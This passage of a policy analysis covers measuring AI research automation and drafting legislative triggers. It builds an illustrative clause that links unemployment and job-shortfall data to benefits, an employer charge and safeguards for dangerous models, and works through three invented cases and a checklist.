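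| OpenAI: two-to-four-hour tasks agents completed unaided, October | 46% | No |
| Anthropic: research and development led by Claude, August | 26% | No |
| Google DeepMind: code changes without human steering or contribution, October | About 12% | No |

Working time is the worst of the four for this purpose, because an agent that spends all night on a failed experiment adds to the total. Anthropic's measure comes closest to RAND's wording. It covers all of the company's AI research and development and gives more weight to tasks that take people longer. Under this measure, Claude leads a task if it completes most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. The weakness is that Claude itself provides some of the ratings.

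Claude's share was under 1 percent in February, so it rose by roughly four points a month. At that pace, it would pass 50 percent in early 2027. Officials who wanted to use RAND's marker would have to agree on a definition soon.

The weights need to be chosen as carefully as the threshold. Suppose researchers spend 40 hours of a 100-hour project writing code and 60 designing experiments. AI then takes over all the coding, and the researchers spend the saved 40 hours on design. AI does 40 percent of the work if tasks are weighted by the original hours, but none if they are weighted by the hours people work now, because coding no longer takes any of their time. A reporting rule should keep the original weights for several years and require companies to publish results under both the old and new weights when they update them.

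### Headcount, hiring and computing

Companies and outside evaluators have begun to publish lists of what to track. OpenAI's November list includes agent use compared with labor costs, how researchers spend their time, and the number of experiments they run. METR looked at headcount and computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public measures: how much research and development AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power.

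Headcount is the easiest of these to check, since companies already report employees to tax authorities, but it can be badly misleading. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, and AI does 20 percent of the research. A year later it has 1,300 researchers, and AI does 60 percent. Measured in the work of one researcher, the totals are:

| | People's work | AI's work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 250 | 1,250 |
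| Second year | 1,300 | 1,950 | 3,250 |

Hiring rose 30 percent while the work AI did increased almost eightfold. The company might hire more people because AI makes each of them more productive. A trigger based on falling headcount would not activate in that case, and one based on layoffs of researchers might activate only because a company was short of money.

Automation can also remove work that never appears in a headcount. Some OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents became good at troubleshooting. One team stopped holding them and turned to improving other systems.

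Staff surveys can provide a rough check. OpenAI surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. If six people with agents are worth ten without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. But this estimate comes from answers to a hypothetical question.

Spending on computing has a different problem, which is that it depends on prices as well as on how much work agents do. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents was worth a little over $600 a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. If OpenAI halved those prices, the October figure would fall to $1,200 even if agents did the same work.

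A reporting duty should therefore require companies to report headcount, hires and departures by role, AI's share of the work, and the amount and cost of the computing power it used. They should value agent use at fixed prices.

AI companies should also report how they divide computing power among projects, because a slowdown on one model can leave overall research almost unchanged. When OpenAI tightened security for Astra in August, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the workloads it analyzed fell by 59 percent the following week. Increases for other models offset about 85 percent of that decline.

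### Companies control the evidence

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued in January that policymakers lacked reliable information about AI R&D automation and relied too much on what companies chose to disclose, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026). Sarma and colleagues think developers are best placed to measure this automation, because outsiders would have to infer it from indirect signs. Outsiders therefore need access to the companies' data.

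The difference between Anthropic's public and private reports suggests that companies should have to publish their central estimate and the range around it. From "not yet by a factor of 2" alone, readers can't tell whether the estimate is 1.2 or 1.97. Companies should also have to keep the underlying records, so that an auditor could reclassify a random sample of tasks and compare the results with the published figure.

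Auditors would need to check how much of the work people do. If a duty began once AI worked alone on more than half of all code changes, a company could stay below that threshold by having an engineer approve every change with one click. Anthropic describes Claude diagnosing, repairing and testing a broken system, then asking an engineer whether to deploy the repair. The engineer's decision may be important for safety, but it is a small part of the work. Companies should report the time people spend on each kind of task, with approvals listed separately.

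Some developers already support parts of this. OpenAI believes the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress toward self-improving AI. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. A legal duty would stop companies from withdrawing such access when the results became inconvenient.

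### The competitive cost of disclosure

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much a company may want to keep private. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers.

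Companies can reasonably worry that publishing the details could accelerate the kind of research that the reporting is meant to monitor. If a company revealed that agents had made one kind of experiment ten times faster, rivals would know where to direct their own agents. But secrecy also protects a company from embarrassment and regulation, and outsiders can't easily tell which motive explains a particular redaction.

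Sarma and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem, since a company that reports alone takes on disadvantages that its silent competitors avoid. They suggest industry-wide commitments or government agreements on sharing information. A law could require every large developer to report on the same day, using the same definitions, so that none had to go first.

The law could also require each company to publish its overall share of AI-led work, its estimated speed-up and the uncertainty in both. A regulator would receive the breakdown by task, the records behind it and an unredacted copy of any outside assessment. To withhold anything from the public version, a company would have to justify the redaction to the regulator, which could order publication if the information would not help a competitor.

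## Writing the clause: a worked design and how it would behave

The clause below is illustrative. Nobody has proposed it, and its thresholds are round numbers that would need testing before use. It assumes Congress is worried both that AI will displace workers faster than they can find other jobs and that a developer will build a model capable of serious harm.

### Choosing the parts

Because these worries call for different evidence, the clause gives each its own trigger. Jobs data trigger help for workers and limits on displacement, while capability evaluations trigger safeguards. The help could go to everyone out of work or only to people displaced by AI. Anthropic describes a similar trade-off among ways of raising and sharing money, where broad measures are simple but imprecise and measures tied to displacement are better targeted but harder to run. The clause uses the broad approach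 for benefits and the targeted one for duties on companies.

Under the clause, governments must pay benefits, developers must add safeguards, and employers with at least 500 staff must pay a charge if they reduce the number of exposed jobs too quickly. Employers pay the charge because they decide whether to fill a post, whichever company's model they use.

For benefits, the indicator is the headline unemployment rate. For the charge, the obvious candidate is the gap in unemployment between exposed occupations and the rest, but that gap leaves out graduates who never get a first job. The clause therefore compares employment, using the formula that the Stanford economists applied to young workers:

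Shortfall = 1 − (change in exposed employment / change in other employment)

Each change is this quarter's employment divided by employment in the same quarter two years earlier. The exposed group is the third of workers whose occupations score highest for exposure. BLS would calculate the shortfall from the household survey, using a list of exposed occupations that stays fixed for two years at a time. According to PRIA, H.R. 10044 would authorize $20 million a year for BLS to study AI's effects on work. A similar sum could help pay for this calculation.

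The shortfall has two thresholds, 3 percent and 5 percent. Scaling the survey's sampling error as before gives a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. If nothing had changed, chance alone would push the shortfall past 3 percent in about one quarter in 20, and past 5 percent in about one in 400. The shortfall must pass the higher threshold for two quarters in a row to count, because that threshold can lead to a burdensome duty.

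For dangerous capabilities, the clause names an independent testing body and the question the body must answer, rather than a benchmark, because benchmarks go out of date too quickly.

Somebody also has to confirm that a threshold has been passed. Senator Wyden's 2025 benefits bill has the Secretary of Labor determine state unemployment rates. That is reasonable for benefits, but a cabinet secretary is too exposed to political pressure to decide about restraints. In the illustration, BLS announces whether the numbers have passed their thresholds, and an independent panel judges whether AI is responsible. The panel would need staff, and Anthropic has proposed a small government unit that could serve as that staff, since it would already track AI's effects by sector and flag early signals.

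### Automatic firing or a duty to decide

A trigger can start a duty automatically, or it can require someone to decide whether the duty should start. The Federal Reserve tried a looser version of the second approach in December 2012, when its main interest rate was near zero. It announced that it expected to keep the rate there at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5 percent, inflation forecasts for one to two years ahead were no higher than 2.5 percent, and longer-term inflation expectations remained stable (Federal Reserve, 2012).

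The San Francisco Fed (2013) explained that the levels in the Fed's interest rate guidance were "thresholds, not triggers for action." Once unemployment fell to 6.5 percent, the Fed would be free to raise its interest rate but would not have to. Most Fed policymakers put normal long-run unemployment between 5.2 and 6.0 percent, but they set the threshold higher because interest rates take time to affect the economy. A drafter can likewise choose a level that leaves time for the required action to have an effect.

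Unemployment then fell faster than the Fed expected. In March 2013, most policymakers thought it would not reach 6.5 percent until 2015, but by December it had fallen to 7 percent, according to the Federal Reserve's *Chairman Bernanke’s Press Conference* (2013). That month the Fed added that it would probably hold the rate near zero until "well past" the threshold. In March 2014, with unemployment at 6.7 percent, the Federal Reserve (2014) replaced the number with a promise to consider "a wide range of information."

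Janet Yellen, who had just become chair, gave the reason in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chair Yellen’s Press Conference* (2014). When unemployment was well above 6.5 percent, the unemployment rate alone was enough to show that the economy was far from full employment. As the economy got closer to that goal, the Fed needed many indicators to judge how far it still had to go. One policymaker, Narayana Kocherlakota, voted against the statement, arguing that the new wording weakened the Fed's commitment to bring inflation back up to 2 percent. The Fed did not raise the rate until December 2015.

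Yellen's reasoning suits a central bank, which has a clear goal and revisits the same decision every few weeks. It would be risky in a rule that restrains powerful companies, because the body in charge could replace a numerical threshold with general wording just as the threshold was about to be reached. AI developers have already rewritten their own policies as their models approached the thresholds those policies set. The Fed's statement also set no deadline for a decision and no default if policymakers failed to agree.

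In the illustration, the panel has a duty to decide only on the charge on employers, where the cause of the job losses matters and takes judgment to determine. The panel has 60 days to decide and must publish its reasons. If it misses the deadline, the charge starts anyway, so an administration could not block it by leaving the panel's seats empty. Benefits, reporting and safeguards for dangerous models start automatically, because benefits and reporting do little harm in a false alarm, and failing to start the safeguards when they are needed could be disastrous.

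### Combining indicators

Suppose a rule uses two signals. Let a₁ and a₂ be their chances of a false alarm, and m₁ and m₂ their chances of a miss. If the signals are independent, the combined chances are:

- **Either signal is enough:** false alarm = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂); miss = m₁ × m₂
- **Both are required:** false alarm = a₁ × a₂; miss = 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)

| | First signal | Second signal | Either is enough | Both are required |
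|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 10% | 20% | 28% | 2% |
| Miss | 30% | 40% | 12% | 58% |

In this example, requiring both signals nearly eliminates false alarms but misses more than half of the real events. Accepting either signal catches more of the real events but causes more false alarms.

Real signals are rarely independent, because one recession can move several of them at once. If the second signal gives a false alarm every time the first one does, requiring both leaves the chance of a false alarm at 10 percent, five times what the formula predicts. Misses can overlap too. Two measures based on unemployment will both exclude people who never start looking for work, so accepting either one reduces misses less than it seems to.

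*Has the Recession Started?* (2024) combines the Sahm indicator with a similar one for job vacancies, which measures how far the vacancy rate has fallen from its high of the past 12 months. Its rule triggers when the smaller of the two reaches 0.3 percentage points, so both must be at least that high. It usually triggers earlier than the Sahm rule. In August 2024 the smaller indicator for the United States stood at 0.54 points, but no recession followed.

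The same paper has a second threshold of 0.8 points, above which it treats a recession as certain. Between the two, it converts the indicator into a probability:

(0.54 − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3) = 48 percent

A probability is more useful than a yes or no when a law contains several duties. A reading of 48 percent could trigger longer benefits that require only 20 percent, without triggering a costly restraint that requires 80 percent.

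Searching through many combinations of indicators for the best one is risky because some will match past recessions by luck. *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026), for example, builds 95,832 candidate indicators from unemployment and vacancy figures. Researchers have to check the ones they choose against recessions they did not use to choose them. Nobody can run this check for mass displacement by AI, which has no past cases, so a simple rule with a stated reason for each part is safer than an elaborate one chosen for its fit to past data.

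### Matching duties to evidence

More frequent reporting and another round of model tests take little enough effort to start on weak evidence. Basic reporting should run all the time, because a trigger cannot work without data. Under S. 3108, major companies and federal agencies would report quarterly, according to Sen. Warner's office (2025). In the illustration, similar reports become monthly after a weak signal.

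The charge on employers needs stronger evidence. It also has to cover hiring freezes, which a limit on layoffs would not. An employer therefore pays according to how many exposed jobs disappear, whether it laid people off or left posts empty. Suppose a company has 2,000 such jobs and ends the year with 1,800. The first 5 percent, or 100 jobs, are exempt, and it pays $10,000 for each of the other 100, or $1 million. Citing a reorganization would not reduce the bill, because the company's stated reason does not affect it. A company whose revenue also fell by at least 10 percent would pay nothing.

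### The illustrative clause

1. **Purpose.** This Act supports people without work, slows displacement caused by AI, and requires safeguards for dangerous models.
2. **Benefits.** When the seasonally adjusted national unemployment rate, as first published, averages at least 5.5 percent over three months, every state shall pay up to 13 more weeks of unemployment benefits at federal expense.
3. **Reports and tests.** When section 2 applies, or the shortfall is at least 3 percent in any quarter, covered developers and employers shall report monthly instead of quarterly. The testing body shall retest the leading models within 30 days.
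4. **Finding on cause.** When the shortfall is at least 5 percent for two quarters in a row, the panel shall decide within 60 days whether AI is a main cause, and publish its reasons. If it finds that AI is, or makes no decision, section 5 takes effect the next month.
5. **Charge.** An employer with at least 500 staff, counting affiliated companies, shall pay $10,000 for each exposed job lost in a year beyond the first 5 percent. An employer whose revenue fell by at least the same percentage is exempt. The money shall pay for credits to employers that hire people into their first jobs.
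6. **Safeguards.** When the testing body cannot rule out that a model can break into well-defended systems without human help, the developer shall secure the model and withhold it from outside users. These duties end when the testing body confirms that the safeguards work. Jobs data shall not delay or cancel them.
7. **Ending.** Sections 2 and 3 cease to apply after two quarters below their thresholds, provided that the share of adults with jobs is not falling. Section 5 ends when the shortfall has been below 3 percent for two quarters, or after two years unless Congress renews it. While section 5 applies, BLS shall keep the original comparison quarter.
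8. **Missing data and waivers.** If one month's data are missing, BLS shall average the other two. The president may suspend a duty for up to 90 days on grounds listed in this Act. High unemployment is not one of them.
9. **Review.** The testing body shall review section 6 every six months. BLS and the panel shall review the other thresholds every two years. This Act expires after six years.

The ending rules guard against two misleading recoveries. In one, unemployment falls because people leave the labor force, which shrank by 1 million in the year to November 2026, as Rainey reported. The clause therefore also checks employment.

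The other misleading recovery comes from the formula, which measures the shortfall against employment two years earlier. Two years into a freeze, the comparison quarter starts to fall within the freeze, so the shortfall would shrink toward zero even if none of the jobs had come back. Keeping the original comparison quarter prevents this. Because the charge is limited to two years, Congress has to reconsider whether income support would work better by then.

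H.R. 10044 shows why the waiver needs limits. According to PRIA, the Treasury could suspend or adjust the bill's tax in extraordinary national emergencies. An official might well call mass unemployment such an emergency, but that is when the tax rate is supposed to be highest.

The reviews run at different speeds because their subjects change at different speeds. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if AI's most important capabilities arrive in the late 2020s.

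### Three invented cases

This example uses a hypothetical economy with 150 million workers, 50 million of them in exposed occupations. Another 6.25 million people are unemployed, which makes the unemployment rate 4.0 percent. The testing body measures capability by asking models to break into 20 well-defended systems.

| | Ordinary recession | Hiring freeze | Dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|
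| Exposed jobs | Fall from 50 to 49 million | Fall from 50 to 47 million | Stay at 50 million |
| Other jobs | Fall from 100 to 96 million | Stay at 100 million | Stay at 100 million |
| Unemployment | Rises to 7.2% in a year | Edges up to 4.1% in two years | Stays at 4.0% |
| Shortfall | −2% | 6% | 0% |
| Systems the model breaks into | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

In the recession, exposed occupations do slightly better than the rest, so the shortfall is negative. In the freeze, employers leave 3 million jobs empty as people retire or quit. The young people who would have filled them never look for work, so the unemployment rate barely moves.

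The next table compares the clause with three simpler designs, each of which imposes costly restraints on AI companies or the employers that use their models when a single indicator reaches its threshold. The thresholds are 5.5 percent unemployment, a 5 percent shortfall for two quarters, and at least one successful break-in for the capability indicator.

| Design | Ordinary recession | Hiring freeze | Dangerous capability |
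|---|---|---|---|
| National unemployment alone | False alarm | Miss | Miss |
| Gap in exposed occupations alone | Correctly does not fire | Fires after two years | Miss |
| Capability evaluation alone | Correctly does not fire | Miss | Fires before release |
| The illustrative clause | Longer benefits, monthly reports and new tests, but no restraint | Monthly reports after 15 months; panel decides after two years | Safeguards before release |

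The clause does better because each indicator starts only the duties it can justify. Pooling the three indicators would not have worked. If any one of them could start the restraints, the recession would cause a false alarm. If two had to agree, nothing would happen in any of the cases, since only one indicator passes its threshold in each. Requiring agreement makes sense for two measures of the same thing, such as employment in the household survey and in payroll records, but not for measures of different problems.

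These cases are tidier than reality, and small changes expose weaknesses in the clause:

- **A recession that hits offices hardest.** If 3 million exposed jobs and 1 million others disappear, the shortfall is just over 5 percent even if AI plays no part. The panel would then be the only protection against a false alarm. It would have to notice that companies using AI, and the rivals losing business to them, had cut no more jobs than other companies.
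- **Sampling error.** A true shortfall of 6 percent would show up as 5 percent or more in only about 70 percent of quarters. Since the clause requires two in a row, it could easily fire late.
- **A slower freeze.** If employers took four years to leave the same 3 million posts empty, the shortfall over any two years would never be much above 3 percent. Reporting would increase, but the panel would never have to meet. Adding a second threshold, such as 8 percent below a fixed starting year, would eventually catch this if the freeze continued.

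Even when the clause works as intended, the charge starts late. The freeze passes 5 percent for a second quarter only after 24 months, and the panel may take two more months. By then all 3 million posts are empty. Requiring only one quarter above 5 percent would save three months but would cause more false alarms.

### Companies and countries outside the rule

A law can cover foreign companies that have customers or employees in the country, which partly addresses Anthropic's worry about companies slowing down alone, although some competitors will always be outside the law's reach.

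Open-weight models are one gap. The tax in H.R. 10044 would reach employers that use them, but only with proof of what each model was for. The illustrative charge doesn't require that proof because it counts jobs, regardless of which software replaced them. So it would also apply to an insurer that closed its claims department and sent the work to a contractor abroad.

It would not reach a foreign insurer that never had American claims staff. This matters more for software companies, whose customers can easily switch to a foreign competitor, than for hospitals, whose patients cannot. Congress could exempt industries that face heavy foreign competition, but every industry would then try to prove that it qualifies.

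Dangerous models are harder to contain because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. But if an equally dangerous model is freely available, withholding another one protects people much less. A drafter could let the testing body relax that part of section 6 after publishing a comparison of the two models. The exception should not cover models that a rival is only about to release, because in a close race every developer could claim that a rival was about to release one.

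Countries that want to adopt matching rules should share a definition of dangerous capability, and perhaps of the shortfall, but not an unemployment threshold. A country where unemployment is normally 7 percent would always be above a 5.5 percent threshold.

### A checklist for judging a clause

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| What harm should it prevent or repair? | The same indicator starts both benefits and safety measures |
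| Who has to act? | The clause refers to "industry" or "government" without naming anyone |
| Could two people calculate the indicator and get different answers? | It leaves out the data series, the averaging, the rounding or which release counts |
| When would it have fired in the past? | Nobody has run a backtest, or it would have been on for years at a time |
| What would it miss? | It relies on unemployment and its supporters worry about hiring freezes |
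| How late would the duty start? | The harm could be over before the first payment or safeguard |
| Does the evidence justify the duty? | An ordinary recession could halt AI development |
| Who confirms that it has fired? | The company or official who would bear the cost |
| What happens if nobody decides? | Nothing |
| Can the people it binds change the threshold? | They can rewrite it as the indicator gets close |
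| When does it end? | It can switch off because people have given up looking for work |
| Who can suspend it? | One official can, for any emergency and any length of time |
| Who is outside it? | A company can escape by changing its supplier, location or job titles |
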